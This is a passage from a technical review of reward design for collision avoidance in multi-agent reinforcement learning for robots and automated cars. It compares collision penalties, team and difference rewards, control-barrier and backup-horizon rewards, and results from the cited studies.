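| Crash probability of the current policy | The cautious policy is better if C is above | Standing still is better if C is above |
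|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.25 · G |
| 10% | 0 | 9 · G |
| 1% | 4 · G | 99 · G |
| 0.1% | 49 · G | 999 · G |
| One in a million | 49,999 · G | 999,999 · G |

Early in training, a robot that crashes in 80 percent of its runs earns more reward on average by standing still once the collision penalty exceeds a quarter of the arrival bonus. Driving cautiously would earn even more, but the robot has not yet learned how, and if it stops moving, it no longer gathers the experience it needs to learn.

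Leite and colleagues settled on rewarding only newly mapped area, so the only penalty for a collision is losing the area the team could otherwise have mapped. With this reward, their drones covered more than 95 percent of the area in three of the training levels. Coverage does not measure how often the drones collided. Leite and colleagues also tested only one penalty size, which is not enough to determine how large a penalty makes the drones stop moving.

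*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a similar choice for simulated cars. An explicit penalty can make the critic underestimate the value of driving at all. The alternative is to remove a car when it collides, so that it loses only the reward for reaching its goal. With enough random exploration, some cars reach their goals by accident, and training makes the actions that led there more likely. Removing the car without a penalty corresponds to C = 0 in the break-even example, so a crash risk of up to 5 percent would still be worth taking.

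Ending an episode at the first collision has mixed effects. The drones did five times better with fixed-length episodes, although Leite and colleagues had expected early endings to encourage avoidance. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) compared several limits on collisions per episode in robot navigation. Robots allowed a few collisions learned faster and succeeded more often than robots whose episodes ended at the first, but robots allowed 50 did worse throughout training. The paper attributes the worse results to repeated, nearly identical crashes that displace other experience in the replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the algorithm learns. The drones trained with PPO, which learns from fresh experience instead, and this may be why unlimited collisions did them less harm.

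### Larger penalties and wider gaps

A larger collision penalty may not keep a policy farther from obstacles. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested a higher penalty of 5 on policies that trained with a radius of 3 centimetres. The average smallest gap at that radius was 9.9 millimetres, indistinguishable from the result with the default penalty. When the radius increased to 5.5 centimetres, only one of ten training runs at the higher penalty produced a policy that succeeded safely at least half the time, compared with one of 30 at the default.

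Adding a potential field to the reward, which also acts before contact, widened the gap. Increasing a pure collision penalty creates no direct preference for a wider gap, because the penalty is still zero whenever there is no collision. The experiment covered only two raised penalties, one of them in just two runs, and the paper does not rule out an effect from a larger one.

With several agents, sweeping the penalty usually shows a trade-off between task performance and safety. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that must spread out over an area without colliding. An automatic rule raises the penalty as long as any collisions occur, up to a cap. Because the target is zero collisions, the cap largely determines how strong the penalty becomes, and the experimenters vary it to measure how much coverage the team gives up for safety.

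### Raising the penalty during training

The last column of the table suggests using a curriculum, which starts with an easy version of a task and makes it harder. A penalty of 9 · G would stop a policy that crashes in most of its runs, but not one that crashes in one run in a hundred. A designer can therefore start with a small penalty, or none, and raise it as the crash rate falls. The final penalty still has to be high enough to make caution worthwhile, which brings back the variance problem when the risk is very small.

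*Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a related idea on a single real robot that uses a camera to find objects. A version trained in a single stage with collision penalties reached its target without a collision in one of 15 trials, while a version that learned to explore and to avoid collisions in separate stages did so in four of 15. The result fits the argument, but the sample is small. If both versions were equally good and the five successes were split between them at random, the two-stage version would get at least four about one time in six. Neither version was close to reliable, and the paper reports further gains from adding an input that predicts collisions.

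### One policy for many penalties

A designer can make the collision penalty an input to the policy instead of choosing one value before training. Several recent driving simulators do this in self-play, where copies of one policy drive all the cars. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), each car receives ten numbers at the start of an episode, most of them reward weights. The penalty for a collision is α + 0.1·v, where v is the car's speed and α is a random number between 0 and 3. The network observes α, so it can learn to drive more carefully when α is higher. After training, the experimenters fix the numbers to get a particular driving style.

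A conditioned policy covers the whole range of weights in one training run, which takes much less training than a separate policy for each setting. The designer can then choose the weight by measuring collisions and arrivals at several settings. *SPACeR* (2025) instead trained 22 separate policies with different reward weights, for a billion steps each, to obtain varied drivers. Some of those settings slightly rewarded collisions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) varies the weights for each car during training and uses a single fixed setting afterwards.

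How much reward a car loses in a crash depends on the penalty weight and on whether the crash ends its run. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a car earns 0.25 for each waypoint and loses α·(1 + 0.1·v) for a collision, where v is its speed in metres per second and the weight α is between 0 and 1. A collision also ends the run if α is at least 0.5. At 10 metres per second, a car with α = 0.49 loses 0.98, slightly less than the reward for four waypoints, and drives on. A car with α = 0.5 loses 1 point and any reward from the rest of its route. The total loss therefore jumps at α = 0.5, although the penalty itself increases smoothly with α.

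*CounterPlay* (2026) measured the effect of such settings after training by running its driving policy under normal and aggressive reward settings and one halfway between them. The halfway setting nearly matched the aggressive one's driving score and had a slightly lower at-fault collision rate, 1.79 percent instead of 1.92 percent. A second policy, trained to imitate cautious driving, had fewer at-fault collisions than *CounterPlay*'s policy did under the normal setting, but a much lower driving score.

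Conditioning also changes the traffic in which the policy learns. *Pictura* (2026) draws each car's weights independently at the start of every episode, with collision weights between 0 and 3. A car with a high collision weight therefore meets others that receive little penalty for hitting it, and it cannot rely on them to give way.

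## Individual rewards, team rewards and who pays for a collision

In the earlier crossing example, each robot received reward only for its own journey, so each did better if the other waited. If each receives the sum for both journeys, it gets 424.2 whichever robot waits, so neither gains by going first. Dividing the reward differently among agents can therefore change who gives way, even if every bonus and penalty stays the same.

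### Own rewards, team rewards and mixtures

With individual rewards, an agent's return counts only its own progress, arrival and collisions. The agent still gives way when a crash would lower its return more than waiting would. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, explain yielding between simulated cars this way. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out that individual rewards give an agent no reason to help when only others benefit. For example, a robot that reaches its goal and parks in front of a doorway loses no reward by blocking the others.

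With a team reward, every agent receives the sum R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N. An agent now benefits from clearing the doorway, and from giving way whenever the others gain more than it loses by waiting. A crash can also raise the team's total. With a bonus and a penalty of 15 each, as in Long and colleagues, a robot that drives into a wall and frees the way for three others loses the team 30 points, the penalty plus its own missed bonus, but gains it 45. Peng and colleagues warn that cars may sacrifice themselves for the group's reward.

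Team rewards also encourage free riding. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) describes lazy agents that receive more than they contribute and so have no incentive to improve. A robot that never sets off lowers the team's sum by its whole arrival bonus, so the best team has no free riders, but this loss is hard to detect during learning. If the returns of 32 robots vary independently and by the same amount, their sum has 32 times the variance of one robot's return, while the effect of one robot's action stays the same size. Estimating that effect equally well from the sum takes about 32 times as many episodes. A centralized critic can remove part of this variation.

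Peng and colleagues use a weighted mixture instead:

r_mix = cos φ · r_own + sin φ · r_neighbours,

where r_neighbours is the average reward of the cars within ten metres. The angle φ comes from social psychology, where social value orientation describes how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. At 0° the car is selfish, at 90° it counts only its neighbours' reward, and at negative angles it gains when they do badly. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about either party. The difference matters for collisions, because a selfish driver still tries to avoid crashes that would hurt itself.

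Designers can also add team terms to individual rewards. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Su and Aouf, 2026) gives drones a bonus only when all of them are near their goals at the same time, and penalizes them in proportion to the gaps between their arrival times. A drone that blocks a slower one therefore loses reward too. However, the team can also reduce the gaps by delaying its fastest drone.

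### Credit assignment and difference rewards

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. A classic method is the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received without this agent's contribution:

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

Here z is what all the agents do, z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i's contribution, and G is the team's reward. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives this formula two aims: to align the agent's reward with the team's and to reduce the noise from other agents. The rewards are aligned because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so an action that raises D_i raises G by the same amount. The noise falls because the rewards of agents that i does not affect appear in both terms and cancel, so a near miss at the far end of a hall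 no longer changes the reward of a robot at the door.

In the crossing example, A would earn 217.4 if B were absent. If B waits, its difference reward is 424.2 − 217.4 = 206.8, the same as its individual return. If neither robot waits, B's difference reward is −29.8 − 217.4 = −247.2, because B's presence also kept A from arriving. With difference rewards, B gains 454 points by waiting, about twice as many as with individual rewards.

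Someone has to calculate what would have happened without the agent. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that this requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to the same moment. The designer also has to choose a default action to put in place of the agent's own. For robots this choice matters a great deal, since a robot that stops in a doorway still blocks it, while a robot deleted from the scene does not. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) avoid the choice by averaging over all the actions that the agent's policy might have taken, and use a learned critic Q instead of a simulator:

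A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | o_i) · Q(s, a with a′ in place of a_i),

with the sum running over the possible actions a′.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compared rewards under the same learning algorithm. To compute an agent's difference reward, the simulator replayed each step without that agent's fire suppression and took the difference between the two outcomes. The final burn score (lower is better) was 20.9 percent with difference rewards and 26.6 percent with a shared reward. Difference rewards also beat a local reward, and they won in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. The result supports the argument about noise, but firefighting is a different task from navigation.

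*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the same subtraction to credit each agent with the coverage it adds. Its main reward contains no collision term, because a separate cost handles collisions.

### Charging for a collision

Garg and colleagues point out that obstacle avoidance can be defined for each agent separately, whereas avoiding collisions between agents is a property of their joint state. A robot that hits a wall is the obvious one to penalize, but when two robots collide, the designer has to decide which of them gets the penalty.

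Penalizing both robots in a collision gives each a reason to make up for the other's mistakes, for example by braking for a robot that should have waited. But the penalty also falls on robots that could not have prevented the collision, such as one standing still when another hits it from behind. This adds noise to learning and may teach robots to avoid busy places. Penalizing only the robot at fault removes that noise but weakens the other robot's reason to brake, since it now loses at most its arrival bonus in a crash.

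A simulator also needs a definition of fault that it can compute. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), a method for connected cars at intersections, attributes a collision to the car's earlier decision to cross. This determines which of a car's decisions is penalized, but both cars may be penalized if both decided to cross.

The penalties can also be unequal. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a crossing game in pairs, one as a pedestrian and one as a vehicle. The first to cross earned 50 points, but if they collided, the vehicle lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150. Even when neither player had an advantage in starting position or speed, the vehicle was more likely to go first. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the unequal penalties, though players may also have been following habits from real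 streets.

### A doorway game

In this illustrative game with made-up payoffs, two identical robots reach opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for one. Each decides at the same moment whether to go or yield, and receives the reward in the table.

| This robot | Other robot goes | Other robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | −C | 1 |
| Yields | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A central controller that commands both robots would send one first and the other second, for a total of 1.8. It would never cause a collision, even with C = 0. Separate robots with individual rewards can also settle on this arrangement, which is a Nash equilibrium, as in the crossing example.

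Now suppose that both robots run the same policy and receive the same observation. The policy cannot tell one robot to go and the other to yield. It can only set a probability g of going, and each robot then makes its own random draw. With individual rewards, a robot expects (1 − g) − g·C from going and 0.8g + 0.5(1 − g) from yielding. In the symmetric equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

g = 0.5 / (C + 1.3).

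With a shared reward, the expected sum for both robots is

1 + 1.6g − (2C + 2.6)·g²,

and the common policy with the highest sum has

g = 1.6 / (4C + 5.2).

| Outcome | Individual, C = 1 | Individual, C = 10 | Shared, C = 1 | Shared, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go and collide | 4.7% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.13% |
| One goes, one yields | 34.0% | 8.5% | 28.7% | 6.8% |
| Both yield | 61.2% | 91.3% | 68.2% | 93.0% |

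Sharing the reward lowers the collision rate by 36 percent for any collision penalty C, because each robot takes the other's loss into account. Raising C lowers the rate much further, but mostly by making both robots yield. With individual rewards, C would have to be about 499 to reduce collisions to one in a million encounters, and both robots would then yield in 99.8 percent of encounters.

No finite penalty brings the collision rate to zero. When g is small, the chance that exactly one robot goes is about 2g, while the chance that both go is only g², so some small g is worth the risk however large C is. This holds even for altruistic robots, which count only the other robot's reward. They still go with probability 0.3 / (C + 1.3), because a robot that goes while the other yields spares the other a standoff. At C = 1 they collide in 1.7 percent of encounters, but they both yield so often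 that their total reward is no higher than that of two selfish robots. Difference rewards lead to the same g as the shared reward, because they change how easily the robots learn but not the team's objective.

The finite-penalty theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes a single controller, which never needs to choose at random. When two robots must share a policy and an observation, a deterministic policy makes them both go or both yield, and a random policy does better than either. A penalty that is enough for a single controller with full control may therefore not be enough for separate agents that share a policy and an observation.

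The game reduces an encounter to one simultaneous choice. Real robots choose many times a second and can brake if they see the other move, so the game best describes the last moment at which braking still helps. But robots that both yield have to try again. If they kept using the individual-reward probabilities until at least one went, 12 percent of encounters would end in a collision at C = 1, and 2.3 percent at C = 10.

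### Breaking the symmetry

Any difference that both robots can observe lets a single policy give them different roles. If the robot with the lower serial number always goes first, the doorway game has no collisions at any C. The robots can also use a signal or a memory of who went first last time. They could compare their distances to the door, but measurement errors can make this rule fail when the distances are close. If the distances are exactly equal and the errors are independent, there is a one in four chance that both robots conclude they are nearer.

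Yang and colleagues found evidence of this effect in self-play, where policies play against copies of themselves. They gave language models written principles for the crossing game and trained small networks to imitate the models' decisions. One principle was that the player with the better starting position, the higher speed or the smaller collision penalty should take priority. Policies without this principle consistently scored lower in self-play, even though their inputs showed which role they had.

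A designer can also fix the order of decisions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) uses a leader, which chooses its action a₁ = μ₁(o₁), and a follower, which observes that action before choosing a₂ = μ₂(o₂, a₁). In the doorway game, a follower that sees the leader go will yield, because 0.8 is better than −C. The leader can expect this, so it goes. In the paper's merging test, a fixed order was not enough, since an earlier leader–follower method still had about a 10 percent chance of collision after training. The paper's version, which adds a safety constraint, had no collisions after convergence.

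A rule about fault can also break the symmetry. Suppose the robot on the left receives the full penalty of 2C for any collision, and the robot on the right receives none. Two stable arrangements remain, because the right-hand robot still does better by yielding if the other always goes. Which one the robots learn is a problem of equilibrium selection. At C = 1, the right-hand robot gains from going if the left-hand robot goes in fewer than 38 percent of encounters, while the corresponding threshold for the left-hand robot is 15 percent. Training that starts from random behaviour is therefore more likely to end with the right-hand robot going first.

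Agents that learn together may also adopt conventions that outsiders do not share. Peng and colleagues replaced a quarter of the cars at a simulated tollgate with rule-based drivers. The success rate fell from 82.9 to 43.6 percent for cars with individual rewards, but only from 86.1 to 85.7 percent for cars with mixed rewards. But in a car park where they replaced three quarters of the cars, the success rate with mixed rewards fell from 65.0 to 38.5 percent, below the 49.7 percent for individual rewards.

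### Comparisons in driving

Peng and colleagues also compared the rewards directly in five traffic scenes that began with 10 to 40 cars. The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their destinations, averaged over eight training runs.

| Reward for each car | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
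| Average of its neighbourhood | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| Learned mixture | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| Average of all cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coordinated policy optimization (CoPO) learns the mixture. It updates the policy using the mixed reward, then adjusts the angle φ so that such updates raise the average reward of all cars. φ starts at zero and tends to rise during training. Learning φ removes the need to search for it by hand, which the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes as the main difficulty of mixing rewards.

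The mixture helped most at the intersection, which has no traffic lights, so cars constantly have to settle who goes first. Its lead at the roundabout was smaller than the spread between training runs. The zeros in the last row show that the cars failed to learn, since Peng and colleagues prove that cars which all maximize the average reward also maximize the team's total. They suggest that a car cannot connect its own behaviour with an average over so many others. Longer training might have helped, since these runs lasted only about a million simulation steps, far fewer than those of Dergachev and colleagues.

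Another result is a reason for caution about the smaller gaps. When Peng and colleagues drew φ at random from a narrow range around zero, which makes the reward almost individual, success was about ten points higher at the intersection and 22 points lower at the tollgate than with purely individual rewards. The tollgate figure is identical to the individual-reward figure for the intersection, so it may be a copying error. The success rates also don't separate crashes from driving off the road. They report fewer crashes for CoPO, but only in charts with normalized scales.

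Newer studies report collision rates, but most change several things at once. *Trust-MARL* (2025) studies cars that learn to merge onto a motorway. In dense traffic with only automated cars, non-cooperative learners had a collision rate of 4 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a cooperative method. The cooperative method also models trust between vehicles, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

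Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two policies for their crossing game. The first learned mainly from its own score and ended with an estimated collision probability of about 0.15. The second ended with about 0.05. It received extra rewards for both players' combined score, for predictable behaviour and for complementary social value orientations, meaning that one player takes priority and the other yields. Its reward also put twice as much weight on the predicted probability of a collision, and the experiment did not test that change separately. In a tournament between ten policies, the first policy had a fairly high score of its own but a notably lower combined score with its opponents. The second policy ranked first on both scores.

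A social term in the reward can benefit the agents that receive it. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) simulated 111 travellers choosing routes through a real road network, ten of them in automated cars. When the automated cars' rewards included the extra travel time they caused others, six of the ten had shorter journeys than with selfish rewards, and the average travel time of all travellers fell. However, choosing a route in this model involves no risk of collision.

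*COLMAR* (2026) studied agents that move around a scene to build a 3D model of it, and tested the effect of removing parts of their reward one at a time. The collision rate was 0.07 with the full reward, 0.08 without the team bonus, and 0.14 without any of the penalties.

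## Rewards computed from a safety condition

A proximity penalty depends only on the gap between two vehicles and ignores their speeds and brakes, which determine whether they can still avoid a collision. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, but only 16 centimetres from 5. A penalty zone wide enough for the fast car also penalises slow cars for queueing, and one narrow enough to avoid this penalises the fast car only when it is too late to stop.

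### Time to collision

One remedy is to measure the danger in seconds. The time to collision is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current velocities. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, compare a penalty of this kind with one based on distance. Both have the same shape:

r_distance = −(d₀ − d)/d₀ for distances d below a threshold d₀
r_time = −(t₀ − t)/t₀ for times to collision t below a threshold t₀.

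*Reinforcement Learned Distributed Multi-Robot Navigation with Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle Shaped Rewards* (2022) also uses expected collision time rather than distance, because it accounts for relative velocity. The expected collision time affects a robot's reward when the robot's chosen velocity lies in a velocity obstacle, which is a set of velocities that would lead to a collision. *DRL-VO* (2023), which steers a single robot through crowds, uses velocity obstacles to compute a desired heading and rewards the robot for following it, but keeps a distance penalty.

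The assumption of constant velocity causes errors. A car travelling one metre behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, even though it would crash if the car in front braked hard. A fixed threshold also suits only one speed. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared has to start braking when the time to collision is 0.4 seconds at 5 metres per second, 0.8 seconds at 10 and 2.5 seconds at 30.

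### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function starts from a safety margin h(x), which is nonnegative when the joint state x is safe. For two cars, h can be the gap between them minus a required clearance. The condition on their actions is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(state), with λ above 0 and at most 1.

If λ is 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per time step. A margin that starts at 10 metres must be at least 8 metres after one step, 6.4 after two and (1 − λ)ᵏ · 10 after k steps. If a team starts in the safe set and its actions always satisfy the condition, the margin can approach zero but never become negative, so the team stays in the safe set, a property called forward invariance.

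*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) defines h as a control barrier function only if every safe state has some action that satisfies the condition. For a real vehicle, that action must also be within the limits of its motors and brakes. Until someone has shown that such an action always exists, h is only a candidate. The gap between two cars is usually just a candidate, because cars that are close together and moving fast may be unable to brake hard enough.

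*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists several places where a learning system can use these functions, including rewards, training losses, constraints and safety filters. A reward computed from the safety condition gives feedback at every step. The review defines safe states by h ≤ 0, so formulas from other papers may need a change of sign.

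### Two cars on a narrow road

To compute the penalty, the simulator takes the actions that the policies have chosen and calculates

μ = h(next state) − (1 − λ) · h(state).

If μ is negative, the actions violate the condition by that amount. To compute the reward, the simulator divides μ by a scale and limits the result to between −1 and 0. Xu and Alrifaee introduced this reward for several vehicles, using a slightly different formula to predict how the margin changes.

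Suppose two cars drive towards each other, each at 10 metres per second, on a road too narrow for passing. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) uses a time step of 0.1 seconds, a λ of 0.2, a maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared and a scale of 2.78 metres. In its simulator, an acceleration changes the speed in one step and the position only in the next, so the condition compares the margins one and two steps ahead. If the margin is now 8 metres and both cars keep their speed, those margins are 6 and 4 metres. The condition requires the later margin to be at least 80% of the earlier one, which is 4.8 metres. Dividing the shortfall of 0.8 metres by the scale gives each car a penalty of 0.29.

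For each margin, the table shows the reward for keeping speed. The time-to-collision column uses a one-second threshold. The last column shows the backup-horizon reward, which Xu and colleagues developed to give earlier warning.

| Margin now | Can the cars still stop? | Time to collision | One-step barrier | Backup horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 m | yes | 0 | 0 | −0.26 |
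| 18 m | only just | −0.10 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 12 m | no | −0.40 | 0 | −0.76 |
| 8 m | no | −0.60 | −0.29 | −0.76 |
| 4 m | no | −0.80 | −0.58 | −0.76 |

The cars need 17.7 metres between them to stop, but the one-step penalty starts only when they are less than 12 metres apart. Even if both then brake as hard as they can, they collide with each still moving at more than 5 metres per second. To keep satisfying the condition from that point, they would have to lose a fifth of their speed in every step, which means braking at 20 metres per second squared, more than three times what their brakes can do.

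Xu and colleagues explain that the condition lets the margin shrink by the same fraction at any speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A smaller λ makes the penalty start earlier but does not remove this mismatch. With λ at 0.05, the two cars could meet the condition with their real brakes, and the penalty would start at about 40 metres. But two cars moving towards each other at 1 metre per second would then be penalised within about 4 metres, although they need less than 0.3 metres to stop.

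The one-second threshold for time to collision triggers a warning at 20 metres, which is just early enough at this speed. If both cars drove at 50 kilometres per hour, the warning would come at 28 metres, but they would need at least 32.

### Looking ahead to a standstill

The backup-horizon reward evaluates the margin along a simulated braking manoeuvre. At every training step, the simulator predicts what would happen if all vehicles braked as hard as possible while steering along the centres of their lanes. It continues the prediction until they have all stopped, which takes up to 26 steps from 50 kilometres per hour. The smallest margin on the way is the backup value B. The reward then applies the barrier condition to B instead of h:

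μ = B(next state) − (1 − λ) · max(B(state), 0).

At a margin of 24 metres, the two cars would stop with 6.3 metres to spare if they braked now. If they keep their speed for one more step and then brake, 4.3 metres remain. The condition requires about 5.1 metres, so they receive a penalty of 0.26 for keeping their speed, while they still have time to stop.

If B is nonnegative, the state is viable, as defined earlier, because braking keeps every vehicle safe forever. The converse is false, since a car may be able to swerve around an obstacle when it can no longer stop in front of it. The reward then penalizes a state from which the car could still escape.

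The maximum with zero matters when B is negative, which happens often early in training. If B is −1 metre, a next value of −0.8 would satisfy the condition without the maximum, and the policy would receive no penalty even though braking would still end in a collision. Taking the maximum makes μ equal to −0.8, and the penalty persists until the vehicles can stop safely again. In the table, the penalty levels off at 0.76 because the predicted overlap of two cars cannot exceed their width of two metres.

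The reward has separate terms for the left lane boundary, the right lane boundary and other vehicles. Each term uses only the worst violation of its type. Xu and Alrifaee's earlier design averaged over all other vehicles, so with twelve vehicles, the largest possible penalty for endangering one of them was 1/33, compared with 1 in the newer design. Both vehicles in a pair receive the penalty, whichever one caused the violation. Computing this penalty requires the positions and actions of all vehicles, but only during training.

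In this model, a team that starts with B ≥ 0 and never violates the condition will never collide. Training on the reward makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

### Thirty policies on two maps

Xu and colleagues compared three safety rewards on maps of a roundabout and an intersection without traffic lights, both in Aachen. They trained ten policies with each reward, five on each map, with 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection. All 30 policies also received the same rewards for progress and arrivals and the same penalties for collisions and deadlocks. The two barrier rewards used the same margins and the same λ of 0.2, so they differed only in the length of their look-ahead.

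After training, every policy drove on both maps for three runs of one simulated minute each, with no safety filter. The collision rates in the table are per kilometre driven by all vehicles. They include contact with lane boundaries, and a collision between two vehicles counts twice.

| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Arrivals per second, training map | Collisions per km, unseen map | Arrivals per second, unseen map |
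|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Backup horizon | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

On the training map, the backup-horizon reward reduced collisions by 93 percent compared with the one-step barrier. The difference between the two rates is far larger than their standard errors, which are 0.02 and 0.06. The remaining rate is 0.05 counted collisions per kilometre, or one every 20 kilometres. At the speeds seen in training, the ten policies together covered roughly 140 kilometres in these runs, so this rate is based on about seven counted collisions.

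Some of the improvement may come from slower driving. Late in training, these policies drove at 38 to 40 percent of the speed limit, and the others at 47 to 51 percent. This shortens stopping distances by about a third, which is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold drop in collisions by itself. The slower cars still completed about as many journeys, probably because fewer of them crashed and had to restart on a new route.

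The one-step barrier was hardly better than time to collision on the training map and worse on the unseen one. In the earlier test by Xu and Alrifaee, it had earned a higher total score than both distance and time to collision, and had been less sensitive to the choice of threshold. Differences in scale may explain the change, because looking one step ahead is a much smaller handicap for model cars than for full-sized ones. The model cars in the earlier test had a top speed of 1 metre per second and could brake at 5 metres per second squared, so they could stop within 10 centimetres, less than the distance between their axles. A full-sized car at the speed limit needs about three and a half times its own length to stop.

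Even the backup-horizon policies collided about twelve times as often on the unseen map as on their training map. Although the safety condition applies to any map, the policies had learned to satisfy it only on the one they were trained on. Xu and colleagues therefore add a filter that checks the condition while the cars are driving.

### When every route approaches something

A barrier reward can also stop a team from reaching its goals. Yang, Werner and colleagues combined such a reward with a safety filter during training, then removed the filter. They tested the method on a simulated robot navigating around obstacles and on a humanoid climbing stairs. They warn that reward shaping alone does not enforce safe actions during training and is often sensitive to the penalty weights.

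Gadipudi and colleagues adapted this reward to teams. At each step, it adds

w · [sum of barrier violations + exp(−‖u − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1],

where each violation is zero or negative, u is the action that the policy proposed, u_safe is the filter's correction and w is a weight. The part after the sum penalizes the policy for needing the filter. The table shows results without the filter for robots that sense only their surroundings. Collision rates are the percentage of episodes with any collision, and goal rates are the percentage of robots that arrived.

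| Robots and obstacles | Collisions, instant speed changes | Goals, instant speed changes | Collisions, limited acceleration | Goals, limited acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0% | 99.3% | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 5.7% | 37.7% | 22.7% | 99.3% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 4.7% | 0% | 44.0% | 11.4% |

The reward worked well for one robot. With three robots, four obstacles and limited acceleration, 44 percent of episodes contained a collision and only 11 percent of the robots reached their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the reward penalizes approaching any constraint, and that every route through a crowded crossing approaches one. With the filter still on, the robots reached only 0 to 13 percent of their goals, so removing it did not cause the low goal rate.

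A barrier condition permits a slow approach. For robots that can change speed instantly, it limits the closing speed, in metres per second, to three times the margin in metres. A robot heading straight for an obstacle at 2 metres per second therefore starts to lose points when its margin falls below 0.67 metres. If it is that close to several obstacles or robots at once, the violations add up, whereas the backup-horizon reward counts only the worst violation of each type.

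With the same learning algorithm and filter but no barrier reward, every robot in the hardest setting reached its goal, but 98.3 percent of episodes contained a collision. Adding the barrier reward more than halved the collision rate but kept most robots from reaching their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues had tried weights of 0.3, 1 and 3 for the barrier reward, with one training run each. They chose 3 because it gave the fewest collisions, which may have favoured robots that hardly moved.

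The arrival bonus should still have made most crossings worthwhile. In the earlier example of two crossing robots, the bonus at step 80 was worth about 198 points after discounting. Penalties would have to average about 3.6 points per step over the whole journey to cancel it. A robot whose every proposal needs a large correction can lose almost 3 points per step from that alone, so an average of 3.6 is possible. If the penalties were lower, the team failed to learn a worthwhile crossing, much like the drones that learned to stay where they were.

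These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because the experiments differ in more than the reward. Xu and colleagues trained without a filter, so their policies were exposed to the consequences of unsafe actions. In the tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, the filter hid those consequences, and the learning algorithm tended to overvalue unsafe proposals. Gadipudi and colleagues avoided this by training the policy to imitate the filter's corrections. The original CBF-RL method used a different algorithm, PPO, for single robots.

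### Rewards from formal specifications

Barrier rewards are derived from a condition on each step. A designer can instead derive a reward from a requirement on the whole run, such as the room-crossing formula "always avoid collisions and eventually reach the goal."

Some temporal logics define a number, called robustness, that measures how well a run satisfies a formula. For "always keep a nonnegative margin", robustness is the smallest margin during the run. The backup value B is the same kind of minimum, taken over a simulated braking manoeuvre. But a return is a sum, so it can be high even if one step violates the condition. If the margin is 1 metre for 99 steps and −0.1 metres for one step, the robustness is −0.1 metres, while the margins sum to 98.9 metres.

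Averaging robustness over time can also reward the wrong behaviour. Paul, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent Path Finding for Timed Tasks using Evolutionary Games*, describe a task in which an agent must reach its goal quickly. An agent that does so and then wanders off gets a lower score than one that takes a detour and stays at the goal for longer.

A weighted automaton computes the reward. It is a small machine that tracks an agent's progress on its task and outputs a number at every step. Here it needs to remember only whether the agent has reached its goal. The agent loses *a* for every step before arrival, gains *b* when it first arrives and loses *c* for a collision. The designer chooses *b* ≥ *c* > *a*·*T*, where *T* is the time limit.

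Paul and colleagues claim that a positive total means that the agent arrived in time without a collision. This is not always true under their condition. An agent that collides once and arrives at step t has an undiscounted total of

b − c − a·t.

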